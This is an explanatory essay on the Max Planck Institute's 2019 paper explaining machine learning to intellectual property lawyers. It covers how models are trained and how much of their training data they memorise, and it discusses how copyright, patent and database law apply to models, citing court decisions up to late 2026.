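# The Max Planck Institute's 2019 Paper "Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence"

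## The paper and its account of how a model is made

*Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Drexl, Hilty and colleagues, explains to intellectual property lawyers how machine learning works. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, unlike the older approach of following rules written by a programmer. The 15-page paper consists of ten questions and answers, plus a glossary. Its fourteen authors came from a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. Legal scholars were already debating AI intensely, but according to the abstract, "many technical aspects remain ambiguous and often cause confusion".

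The paper contains little legal argument. Its use to a lawyer is that it takes an AI system apart, so that the lawyer can say which part a legal claim concerns. Four kinds of right matter most:

- Copyright protects the original expression in a work, such as a novel, a photograph or program code, but not the ideas in it.
- A patent gives its owner control, usually for up to twenty years, over a new and inventive technical solution, in return for publishing how the solution works.
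- Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information against unlawful acquisition, use and disclosure, provided that the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.
- The European Union's database right lets the maker of a database stop others from taking substantial parts of it, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The database need not be original.

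Several of these rights may apply to the same system, and even to the same part of it. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's activity report for 2018–2020 (*Tätigkeitsbericht 2018–2020*) gives the example of the trained model, which copyright, patents, trade secrets and the database right might all protect. The group worried that overlapping rights would obstruct innovation.

### Origin and reach

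The research group began work in 2015 under the institute's two legal directors, Josef Drexl and Reto Hilty. It first studied data and opposed creating a new ownership right in it. When the group turned to AI, it started with the technology. The institute explains on its project page, *Regulation of the Digital Economy*, that whether a creation, the tool that made it or the data behind the tool needs legal protection depends largely on technical and economic circumstances.

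Members of the group read the technical literature, interviewed practitioners and, on 11 June 2019, held a workshop with six AI researchers, whom the paper names. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition describes them as postdoctoral-level scientists from various disciplines who worked on machine learning. In its announcement, *Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence from an IP Perspective* (2019), the institute presented the paper as the basis for the group's continuing legal research into how existing intellectual property rights apply to AI and how far the system should change.

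The group numbered the text version 1.0 and invited corrections, but no version 1.1 appears to have followed. The last revision on the paper's SSRN record dates from 22 October 2019, eleven days after the first posting, and Drexl and Hilty's entry in the institute's publication list still showed only the 2019 text in August 2026. The group had planned a larger workshop with engineers, companies and legal scholars in Berlin for March 2020, but postponed it because of the pandemic. In the institute's April 2021 position on AI and intellectual property, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law*, Drexl, Hilty and colleagues (2021) still based their technical understanding on the June 2019 workshop and on reading. A lawyer who uses either text therefore relies on an understanding of the technology that the group formed more than three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

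SSRN, an online repository of working papers, had counted 5,001 downloads of the paper by June 2026. The paper's account of the technology has probably reached more readers through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. WIPO's guide to AI reprints the paper's diagram of a neural network, with credit, and restates much of its explanation of models and weights.

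### From architecture to application

In their answer to the third question, Drexl and colleagues divide machine learning into three stages: people program an architecture, train a model and apply the model to new data. Their example is a system that recognises cats in pictures.

A programmer first chooses the model's architecture, or structure. For pictures, this would typically be a neural network, a set of small mathematical functions arranged in layers. Each function, called a neuron, takes in several numbers and outputs one, which passes to the next layer. The programmer decides how many layers there are and how they connect. The network cannot yet tell a cat from a bus, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each connection counts, and these have arbitrary starting values.

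Training gives the weights useful values. The developers collect pictures, and people mark each one "cat" or "not cat". A program feeds the pictures through the network, compares each answer with the label and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the result is a model, a mathematical function that consists of the architecture and the trained weights.

Then someone applies the model to a picture that was not in the training set. The weights usually no longer change at this stage. The model takes the picture as numbers and outputs a probability, such as 0.93 for "cat". How a person or device then uses that probability is a separate matter, both technically and legally.

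Different people may do the work at each stage. A university team may publish an architecture, a company may train a model with it on pictures from an agency, and a phone maker may build that model into a camera. In such a case, "the AI" is too vague for a lawyer to work out who owns it, but the trained weights are at least a definite object. The 2021 statement by Drexl and colleagues follows a similar order but divides the material differently. It covers the training data separately, then algorithms and models together as "AI as a process", and finally the output.

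Hyperparameters are the settings that people fix before training and that training does not change. WIPO, restating the 2019 paper, counts the architecture among them. Others are the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each correction. The loss function measures the gap between the model's answer and the right answer as a single number, the loss. The training algorithm is the procedure that changes the weights to reduce the loss.

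The training algorithm and the model are separate things, though lawyers easily confuse them because people call both "the algorithm" in everyday speech. The training algorithm is used to make the model, and a company can sell or publish the finished model without handing over the program that trained it.

### One training step

A single neuron is enough to show how training works. Suppose that a picture reaches the neuron as two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. (A real picture would supply many thousands.) The neuron has a weight for each input, 0.4 and −0.2, and a further adjustable number called the bias, here 0.1, which shifts the result up or down whatever the picture contains. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the bias:

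z = (0.4 × 1.0) + (−0.2 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.4

This sum could be any number, so the neuron passes it through the sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.599

The model thus gives the picture a probability of 0.599 of showing a cat. The label is "cat", so the ideal answer would have been 1. A common loss function for such a task is the cross-entropy. For a picture with the label "cat" it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "cat":

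L = −ln(0.599) = 0.513

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. It would have been about 0.01 if the model had output 0.99, but about 4.6 if it had output 0.01.

The training algorithm now has to work out which way to move each number. It uses calculus to find how much the loss would change if the sum z changed slightly. With the sigmoid and the cross-entropy together, the answer is very simple: it is the probability minus the target, 0.599 − 1 = −0.401. The minus sign means that a larger z would make the loss smaller. Each weight affects z in proportion to its input, so the slope is −0.401 × 1.0 = −0.401 for the first weight and −0.401 × 0.5 = −0.201 for the second. For the bias it is −0.401. The algorithm multiplies each slope by the learning rate, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from the old value. The first weight, for instance, becomes 0.4 + 0.201 = 0.601. If the same picture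 goes through the neuron again, the answer has improved:

| Quantity | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.400 | 0.601 |
| Second weight | −0.200 | −0.100 |
| Bias | 0.100 | 0.301 |
| Sum z | 0.400 | 0.851 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.599 | 0.701 |
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.355 |

A large network has millions or billions of weights in many layers. The algorithm finds the slope for each weight by working backwards from the last layer, a method called backpropagation. As in the toy example, each picture moves the weights only slightly, and their final values reflect the whole collection. Drexl and colleagues concluded that the training data are not stored in the model, a claim that needs much more examination than that example allows.

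The label determines the direction of the adjustment. If a tired worker had marked the same picture "not cat", the target would be 0, the slope for z would be +0.599, and the same algorithm would push everything the other way. The probability of "cat" would fall from 0.599 to 0.432. The algorithm would not detect the error, because it has only the label to check its output against. This is one way that inaccurate data can lead to erroneous outputs, as WIPO warns.

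The arithmetic also shows a mistake in the 2019 paper. Drexl and colleagues describe a neuron as turning upstream weights into downstream weights, but a neuron turns incoming signals into an outgoing signal, and the weights only multiply the signals along the way. In the example above, the signals from the picture were 1.0 and 0.5, the weights that multiplied them were 0.4 and −0.2, and the outgoing signal was 0.599. If there were a further layer, 0.599 would travel along a connection with its own weight, say 0.3, and arrive as 0.180.

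Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin give the standard definition in the 2025 draft of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, where a neural unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function to the result. WIPO, which otherwise relies on the paper, also correctly describes neurons as mathematical functions connected by weights. Perhaps the Munich group meant the signals, but the error blurs a distinction that lawyers need when they ask whether the law protects weights as such. Every new picture produces new signals, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A company keeps the weights on its servers, and can license them to a customer or lose them to a thief.

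### Training methods and human work

The cat example is a case of supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. The paper distinguishes two other methods. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in unlabeled data. Given pictures of animals, it might group them by similarity, and a person would then have to recognize that one group is mostly cats. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a reward or a penalty. For example, it might play a game thousands of times, with only the final score counting. A person has to decide what earns the reward, but nobody tells the program the right move in each position.

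The eighth question concerns what humans contribute, and in the cat example they contribute a lot. People decide that the task is recognising cats, design or select the architecture, and gather and label the pictures. They also pick the loss function and the learning rate, test the model on pictures it has not been trained on, and start again if the results are poor. Nobody chooses the value 0.601 for the first weight, which is calculated from the data and the settings. WIPO writes that weights "can evolve autonomously", which is true only in the sense that the training algorithm computed the new value by a rule that a person had chosen. Given the same inputs, it would compute the same value again.

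The amount of this work depends on the method. Labelling can take a lot of effort in supervised learning but isn't needed in unsupervised learning, while in reinforcement learning much of the skill goes into designing the reward. The group applied this within months, in responding to a draft list of policy questions from WIPO that assumed AI can invent autonomously. In *Comments of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, Drexl, Hilty and colleagues (2020) asked for a technical definition of that autonomy first. They cited their own paper for the point that types of machine learning differ in human input and in the resources they need. The objection was fair. As the worked example shows, "the machine did it by itself" may describe the arithmetic correctly and still leave out nearly everything that people did to set it up.

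### What has changed in the basic picture

Drexl and colleagues call supervised learning on labelled data the most common form of machine learning. This is no longer a good starting point for understanding the systems that lawyers now argue about most. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, gets most of its initial training from unlabelled text. WIPO's guide covers such models but does not explain how developers train them either.

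The method is next-token prediction. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage, say "The cat sat on the", and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then checks which token came next. If it was "mat", the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "mat". If that probability was 0.599, the loss is 0.513, as with the cat picture. The algorithm adjusts the weights and repeats the process for the next token, over trillions of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin call this self-supervision, because the right answers are already in the text. To write, the finished model produces one token, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

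The technique was not new in 2019, but it became more important afterwards. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model trained in this way, in February of that year, four months before the Munich workshop. Developers still use the methods described in the paper. After the initial training, they usually train a language model further on sample answers (supervised learning) and then with rewards for good responses (reinforcement learning). The three stages also still apply, but "train a model" now covers several rounds of training, and one company may carry out the first round and another the last.

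To a lawyer, the human contribution does look different, and so does the relation between the model and the works in its training data. For the initial training, people collect and filter text rather than label it, and they later write sample answers and judge responses. A cat classifier learns to output a label, so the photographer's composition matters only as far as it helps to find the cat. In next-token training, the right answer at each step is the next piece of what an author wrote, and the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting it.

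## Training data and whether they stay in the model

A model trained on other people's works raises two separate legal questions, whether the developer copied the works to train it and whether the finished model contains a copy of them. The answers can differ, and whether the copying was lawful doesn't determine how much of a work the model retains. For example, a developer may copy a novel lawfully and still produce a model that can recite it.

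A model's contents also matter to people who had no part in training it. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, explain why under US law in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). They write that if the weights contain a copy of a novel, a company that downloads the weights to its server makes a new copy of the novel, even if nobody ever gets the model to output a line of it.

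### Copying works for training

A training set may contain thousands of protected works, and the collection may carry rights of its own. Copyright protects a database only if someone selected or arranged its contents in an original way. In their 2021 statement, Drexl and colleagues thought that training collections would rarely qualify, because developers choose data for technical rather than creative reasons. For example, a developer might add a thousand photos of cats in poor light to lower a model's error rate.

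The database right fits better, since it rewards investment rather than originality, but the group found that its requirements are disputed. Buying existing pictures counts as an investment in obtaining the contents. Labelling might count as checking and presenting the pictures, and its high cost could well then be enough for protection. But it might also count as creating new data, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has excluded the cost of creating data since two judgments in 2004. A company that pays people to mark 100,000 pictures "cat" or "not cat" therefore cannot be sure that its largest expense counts.

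The main EU rules for the works themselves are the two text and data mining exceptions in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Text and data mining means automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the right holder has not opted out.

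Drexl and colleagues were not satisfied with either. They thought it too uncertain what the exceptions require and cover, and judged the system of copyright exceptions "not flexible enough" for developing AI. EU law has a closed list of exceptions, and in 2019 the Court of Justice refused to allow further ones based on fundamental rights. The group also saw no political chance of the EU adopting fair use, the flexible American defence under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Lemley and Cooper cite two Californian decisions of 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that held training a language model to be fair use, though in *Kadrey* the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. A Delaware court decided against Ross, a company that had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a competing legal research service.

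Trade secret protection can restrict the use of data even where a copyright exception applies. Suppose a university gets a manufacturer's test reports under a contract that restricts their use. The copyright directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the research exception. But, as Drexl and colleagues pointed out, neither this directive nor the trade secrets directive settles how the two interact. The university might therefore be free to mine the reports under copyright law but still violate a trade secret by using what it finds.

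### The claim that the data are not stored

"Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence" (2019) states that "training data is not stored within the model". This is right in one sense. A model has no folder of pictures or texts, and it can still recognise cats after the developer deletes the whole training set. According to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build a language model usually can't point to the weights that hold a given piece of information. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion weights, is also far too small to contain all of its training text without loss.

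Particular texts may still be recoverable from the model. If a passage appears many times in the data, the model can reduce its loss by giving very high probability to that exact sequence of words. Researchers call the result memorisation, which means only that the weights encode a training text closely enough for the model to reproduce it.

The writer Ted Chiang once described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed picture that has lost detail. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann added that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp. The 2019 sentence describes the blurry parts. The group must have known that training data can be recovered from models, since endnote 9 of its paper cites work on this, but a lawyer who quotes only the sentence would not learn of it.

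Whether training data stay in the model matters for finding 10 of the 2021 statement, which concerns models trained on stolen data. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive prohibits selling "infringing goods", which include goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired trade secret. Drexl and colleagues thought that a model trained on such data would probably count as infringing goods. They considered this harmful to society because it would obstruct AI development even where selling the model creates no risk of disclosing the data. They preferred the position in Japan, where government guidelines exclude new models from the equivalent rule.

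That argument works well for a model that learned only general patterns from data such as a rival's machine readings. It fails if the model can reproduce the rival's source code, because selling the weights then discloses the secret too. A lawyer would have to test the particular model before relying on finding 10. The group listed the finding only among those it called "likely".

### Measuring memorisation

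Researchers can test for memorisation without locating anything in the weights. They take a passage that they know or suspect was in the training data, give the model the beginning and compute the probability that it continues word for word. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second once the first is in place, and so on for a continuation of 50 tokens. Small differences per token add up quickly:

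| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.0009 | about 1,060 |
| 0.48 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | about 9 quadrillion |

In a real passage the probabilities vary from token to token, so the first column is best read as a kind of average. The last row is roughly what chance can produce. In a study of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Cooper, Lemley and several colleagues also tested passages that the models could not have memorised. These came from books closely matched to the training data, such as sequels published after training had ended. The probabilities of producing these passages lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶, so a passage that comes out even once in 1,000 tries is strong evidence of memorisation.

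The study's most striking result was that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost exactly. When the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from the book, it had a probability of more than 95% of continuing with the next 50 verbatim, and this held throughout the book. They then gave it a snippet from the opening and used a search procedure to follow the most probable continuation. The model produced all 304 pages, with a 99.2% match to the reference text. Most of the differences were in formatting or came from American spellings where the reference copy had British ones. The same method produced hundreds of pages of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* nearly verbatim from only the first sentence.

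The method recovered no protected passages from Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, though the book was in Llama's training data. The model wrote a plausible first-person pastiche and named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. It had evidently retained something about the book, but names and facts are mostly free for anyone to use.

The researchers did not find the same amount of memorisation of the *Harry Potter* and Orwell books in two earlier Meta models of similar size, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B. Lemley and Cooper mention estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but warn that each figure applies only to a particular model, data set and test. Failing to extract a text doesn't prove that it is absent from the model. In work published in 2026, the same researchers found that many apparent failures were near-verbatim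 copies that a strict word-for-word test would miss because of, say, a changed comma.

All these tests concern the model on its own. A commercial chatbot may filter its answers, so users may never see a text that the model has memorised.

### Whether the weights are a copy

The measurements establish that some models encode some works. Whether such an encoding is a copy in law is a further question, and the answers so far conflict:

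| Decision or work | Material and model | Does the model contain a copy? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, 11 November 2025 | Song lyrics, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Yes | On appeal |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Photographs, Stable Diffusion | No | Judge gave permission to appeal |
| Lemley and Cooper, 2026 | Books, Llama 3.1 70B | Only of works that are easy to extract | Argument about US law, where no court has decided the point |

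GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, which were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied". According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court thought it didn't need to decide how memorisation works in detail. The practical test is whether the model repeatedly gives the same or a very similar text in response to simple prompts, without searching the web. The court also refused to apply the text and data mining exception, which allows copying for analysis, because in its view incorporating whole lyrics into a model goes beyond analysis.

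The same court later extended this reasoning to music in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. Conventus Law reports that the court distinguished suggestive prompts, which push a model towards a particular result, from repeating the same prompt, which does not change the probabilities. Once it had excluded chance and steering, the court accepted a single matching output per work as enough. It held that fixing a work in probability values is a reproduction, since EU law covers reproduction "in any form".

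Critics reply that these rulings confuse what a model can produce with what it contains. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, argues that a model contains no copies as such. Google funded a related article by Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*. Adi Haviv and colleagues, whose argument Lemley and Cooper discuss, compare extracting text from a model to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. A scan may carry information about a picture that someone is looking at, but the picture appears only when a separate system reconstructs it. They argue that the prompt and the extraction procedure likewise help to create the text that researchers then claim to find in the weights.

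Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study generates the text itself. The prompt affects whether the text comes out, but it is not the source of the text. They are surely right on this technical point, since a short snippet cannot supply 304 pages. But this does not show that every such encoding is legally a copy.

The High Court in London reached the opposite result from the Munich court. Getty Images, a picture agency, argued that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge accepted that the model's weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights. She concluded that a model which does not store or reproduce the works is not an infringing copy of them. This is close to what the Max Planck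 group told lawyers in 2019. A single image typically has a limited effect, but models memorise material in exceptional cases, often when it appears many times in the training data. Lemley and Cooper note that the two courts also heard different evidence about different kinds of model. The judgment is therefore weak authority for a model that can be shown to reproduce a given work.

Lemley and Cooper would decide work by work whether a model contains a copy. US law requires a copy to be fixed in a material object, stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. They think that *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B probably meets this requirement, because a short prompt reliably reproduces the book. By contrast, a user can produce *Hamlet* in Microsoft Word only by supplying the text, so nobody would say that Word contains the play.

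The difficult works lie in between. If a passage comes out once in 1,000 tries, the other 999 outputs were surely not already in the model, and Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the infringing one was not either. They admit that the passage may still be far more probable than any single alternative, in which case a procedure that looks for the most probable continuation could return it every time. Whether a work is "easy to extract" then depends partly on the software run with the weights. A court that adopted their test would have to specify the procedure as well as the number of tries.

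Lemley and Cooper's conclusion would not automatically make a developer liable. A court might treat a copy that hardly anyone can extract as trivial or as fair use. If neither defence succeeded, the court could order the model destroyed, a remedy the *New York Times* has requested in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Removing only the offending work is very difficult and perhaps impossible. Lemley and Cooper call their result unsatisfying as policy, partly because it would affect open models most, since every download makes another copy. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in some of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no such clients by July 2026.

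### Retrieval and the *Like Company* case

The three stages in the 2019 paper do not cover retrieval-augmented generation, which many chatbots now use. When a user asks about the news, for example, the system searches the web, fetches relevant articles and gives their text to the model along with the question. The weights do not change, and the model may never have trained on the articles. If the answer repeats a paragraph from one of them, the words may have come from the retrieved page, so the repetition is not evidence that the model memorised it. This is why the Munich court's test excludes web searches.

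*Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, centres on retrieval. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles between June 2023 and May 2024, and that Google trained Gemini's models on them. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog distinguished between copying for training, the model as a possible copy, and the output, and predicted that the Court could avoid ruling on whether the model is a copy. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged caution.

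At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged the risk of memorisation. Google's lawyer conceded that memorisation cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence of it for the articles in this case, as Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 and recommends that the Court refuse to answer the training questions. The Court's press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use", which is what the press publishers' right covers.

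In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar nevertheless discusses training at length, though he warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He examines the preparation and training together, then the trained model separately. Both discussions come under a heading to the effect that using works for training involves reproducing them. He then turns to the text and data mining exception and finds no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works and no unreasonable prejudice to right holders. But even if the Court follows his recommendation, its judgment will not decide whether a model contains a copy.

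The EU court adviser's advice on retrieval is meant to decide the case. He treats the copies a system makes while fetching articles separately from the answer the user sees, and considers that either may infringe the publisher's right, depending on the circumstances. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, gives the two main examples: a system that gets past a paywall to collect an article, and an answer that follows an article's wording so closely that readers can skip the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) called the opinion a setback for Google, but the opinion does not bind the Court. The case was still pending on 16 November, when Schrepel (2026) discussed it in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*.

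## Protecting the trained model and reproducing it

A company that has trained a model to find cracks in aircraft parts will want to keep it from competitors, who may want to copy the weights or train an equally good model of their own. Whether the company can prevent either depends on the part of the system involved. In their 2021 statement, Drexl and colleagues considered several parts separately and graded their findings by confidence, from those that "can be stated" to those that are only "likely".

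| Part | Patent | Copyright as a computer program | Database right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Only within a specific technical use ("can be stated") | No ("likely") | No finding |
| Whole model | Only within a specific technical use ("can be stated") | No ("likely") | Simple models no, complex ones perhaps ("likely") |
| Weights alone | No finding | No finding | No ("likely") |

No separate finding covers the architecture, but as a mathematical design it would presumably be treated like the algorithm. The group did not think these gaps needed filling. According to Finding 16, it "can be stated" that other means already protect algorithms, models and weights sufficiently. These means are trade secrets, contracts, technical barriers and unfair competition law, which prohibits certain dishonest business practices.

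### Patents and copyright

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patents. Drexl and colleagues concluded in finding 14 that a developer can patent an algorithm or model only as part of an invention that applies it to a specific technical task. The company in the example might patent a method of inspecting turbine blades that uses its model, but not the mathematical function itself, so anyone could use the same function to sort music. The group wanted patent offices to apply the exclusion properly so that the building blocks of AI would remain free for anyone to use.

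An EU directive governs copyright in software but does not define "computer program". Drexl and colleagues took the term to mean instructions in a programming language that a computer can execute, and finding 17 is that models and algorithms probably fall outside it. They are less firm in their explanation, where they allow that a model might qualify if someone expresses it in code. Every model that runs on a computer has to take some such form, so this exception could cover all of them.

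The stronger objection to copyright in a trained model is that a program must be its author's own intellectual creation to be protected. Copyright can protect the code a programmer writes to set up the architecture and run the training, but nobody writes the trained weights. The group thought it might be impossible to say when during training a protected work would come into being.

The UK Supreme Court addressed a similar question in patent law in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The company's system uses a neural network to recommend music or other media likely to evoke an emotional response similar to that evoked by a given file. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused a patent in 2022 because it regarded the invention as a computer program. The High Court disagreed, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal.

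In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a neural network is a "program for a computer", because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data. The company that appealed still won, because its claim involved computer hardware, which the court held is enough to take an invention outside the exclusion of programs "as such" from patentability. The court adopted the approach of the European Patent Office (EPO) and abandoned a test that English courts had followed for almost 20 years.

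The headnotes in IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026) add that the program includes the weights, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a computer created the instructions. That makes sense for a rule about which kinds of thing people can patent, but the difference matters in copyright law, which protects only an author's own creation. The same weights can therefore count as a program in patent law, where that makes them harder to patent, and still have no protection as a program in copyright law. A developer could cite the ruling against the idea that a program must be written in a programming language, but the ruling doesn't refute finding 17.

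The ruling matters more for finding 14. If including any hardware is enough to get an invention past the exclusion, the exclusion does little to keep the building blocks of AI free. The Supreme Court left most of that task to a later stage, when the examiner disregards features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character and then asks whether the rest is new and inventive. It sent the application back for this assessment. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the Intellectual Property Office refused the patent again on 1 October 2026, this time for lack of an inventive step, a different ground from its 2022 refusal.

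### The database right and the neuron

EU law defines a database as a collection of independent elements that users can access individually and that are informative on their own. In finding 18, Drexl and colleagues thought that weights probably fail this test because they lose their informative value outside the model, and that simple models, such as a linear regression, contain no separately accessible elements. But they left open whether complex models might be databases, because they thought the functions inside the neurons "can be individually accessed and have independent informative value".

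That suggestion rests on the 2019 paper's mistaken definition of a neuron, which the statement repeats almost word for word. The numbers that pass through a neuron are temporary signals, and the model stores only the neuron's weights and bias. If a neuron turned weights into other weights, as the paper's definition says, it would look rather like an entry in a table, with one stored number going in and another coming out.

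After one training step, the neuron in the earlier example consisted of the numbers 0.601, −0.100 and 0.301. These numbers are accessible to anyone with the file, but a reader cannot interpret them without knowing what the two inputs represent. In a large network, what a neuron's inputs represent depends on all the earlier layers. The group's reason for excluding weights therefore applies to neurons too, so its suggestion no longer holds once the correction is made.

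Whole layers would be a better candidate for an independent element. Developers often take the early layers of an image model, which respond to features such as edges and textures, and build a new model on top of them. In 2015 the Court of Justice accepted that geographical data taken from a Bavarian topographic map could still be valuable to a publisher making its own maps. By analogy, a layer that another developer can reuse might count as an independent element.

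Even then, the developer would have to show the right kind of investment. Drexl and colleagues regarded a trained model as newly created data, so money spent on training data, labelling, computing power and staff would not count. Later investment in an existing model might count. They noted that German courts had begun to distinguish less sharply between creating and collecting data, so the argument has some chance, but a company would be unwise to rely on it.

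### Making the same model twice

Developers who run the same training program twice normally get two different models, because the weights start from random values and the program usually shuffles the training examples. The randomness comes from a random number generator, a program that calculates a series of irregular-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same series, so training again with the same data, settings and seed repeats the same arithmetic and should produce the same weights.

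In practice, the developer may also need the same software and hardware to reproduce the model. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it worked from left to right, because it would round 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. The chips used for training split long sums among many processors, and the order in which these combine their results may vary between runs. The resulting tiny differences can grow over many training steps.

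A different seed usually leads to a different model of about the same accuracy, because many combinations of weights work about equally well. With weights of 0.601 and −0.100, the neuron in the example gave its picture a 0.701 probability of showing a cat. Weights of 0.2 and 0.7 with the same bias would have given the same probability. The weights of such models can differ a great deal, although the 2021 statement suggests that they differ only slightly. Two models that are equally accurate overall may also disagree about particular pictures.

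In a dispute over copying, if two companies' models have identical weights, it is very unlikely that they were trained independently. Different weights are much weaker evidence that there was no copying, since a thief can change stolen weights by training the model a little further.

### Black boxes and patent disclosure

People call neural networks "black boxes" because even a developer who can read every weight often cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer. A patent applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out without undue burden. "Technical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence" states in Finding 15 that applicants can meet this requirement for inventions involving neural networks, despite this opacity.

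A person can follow instructions for making a model without understanding how the result works. Drexl and colleagues would generally expect the applicant to specify the training process, including the algorithm and the criteria for choosing the data. If the exact model matters, which it usually does not, the applicant can add the random number generator and the seed. For a crack detector, for example, it would be enough if a skilled person could train a model that finds cracks about as well, even if its weights differ. The group contrasted this with some biotechnological inventions, which may be impossible to reproduce because of factors nobody can control.

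Daria Kim, a member of the group, later returned to these questions with several computer scientists, four of whom had attended the 2019 workshop. In 2022, Kim, Alber and colleagues published *Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law*, which lists "black box" and "non-deterministic" among the common assumptions that lawyers should examine before reforming patent law. They argued that machine learning changes the core of the patent system far less than many commentators suppose.

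Some applicants fail to disclose enough, though not necessarily because their models are opaque. In decision T 161/18 of 2020, an EPO appeal board found insufficient disclosure for a neural network that estimated pressure in the aorta from blood pressure measured elsewhere in the body. The applicant had written that the training data should cover a wide range of patients, but had not identified any suitable data. Kampmann and Maidl (2026), in *Shedding light on the black box*, an article sponsored by their law firm, discuss six EPO appeal decisions on the minimum that applicants must disclose, and find that some applicants fall far short of it.

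Finding 15 is harder to apply to the largest language models. A skilled person might need thousands of chips and trillions of tokens to follow the instructions, and at some point that might become an undue burden. Developers also have a reason not to seek a patent, because the application would disclose details of data and training that they could otherwise keep as trade secrets.

Researchers can now explain more of what happens inside a model than they could in 2021. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". But their method gave them satisfying insight into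 only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a lawyer still can't expect a developer to be able to explain any given answer.

### Student models

In 2019 the Munich group thought it unrealistic for someone who can only send inputs to a model and look at the outputs to reverse engineer it fully. It also saw that a competitor could get round the owner's exclusivity without doing so, through distillation, which uses the existing model (the teacher) to train a second one (the student) to give the same outputs.

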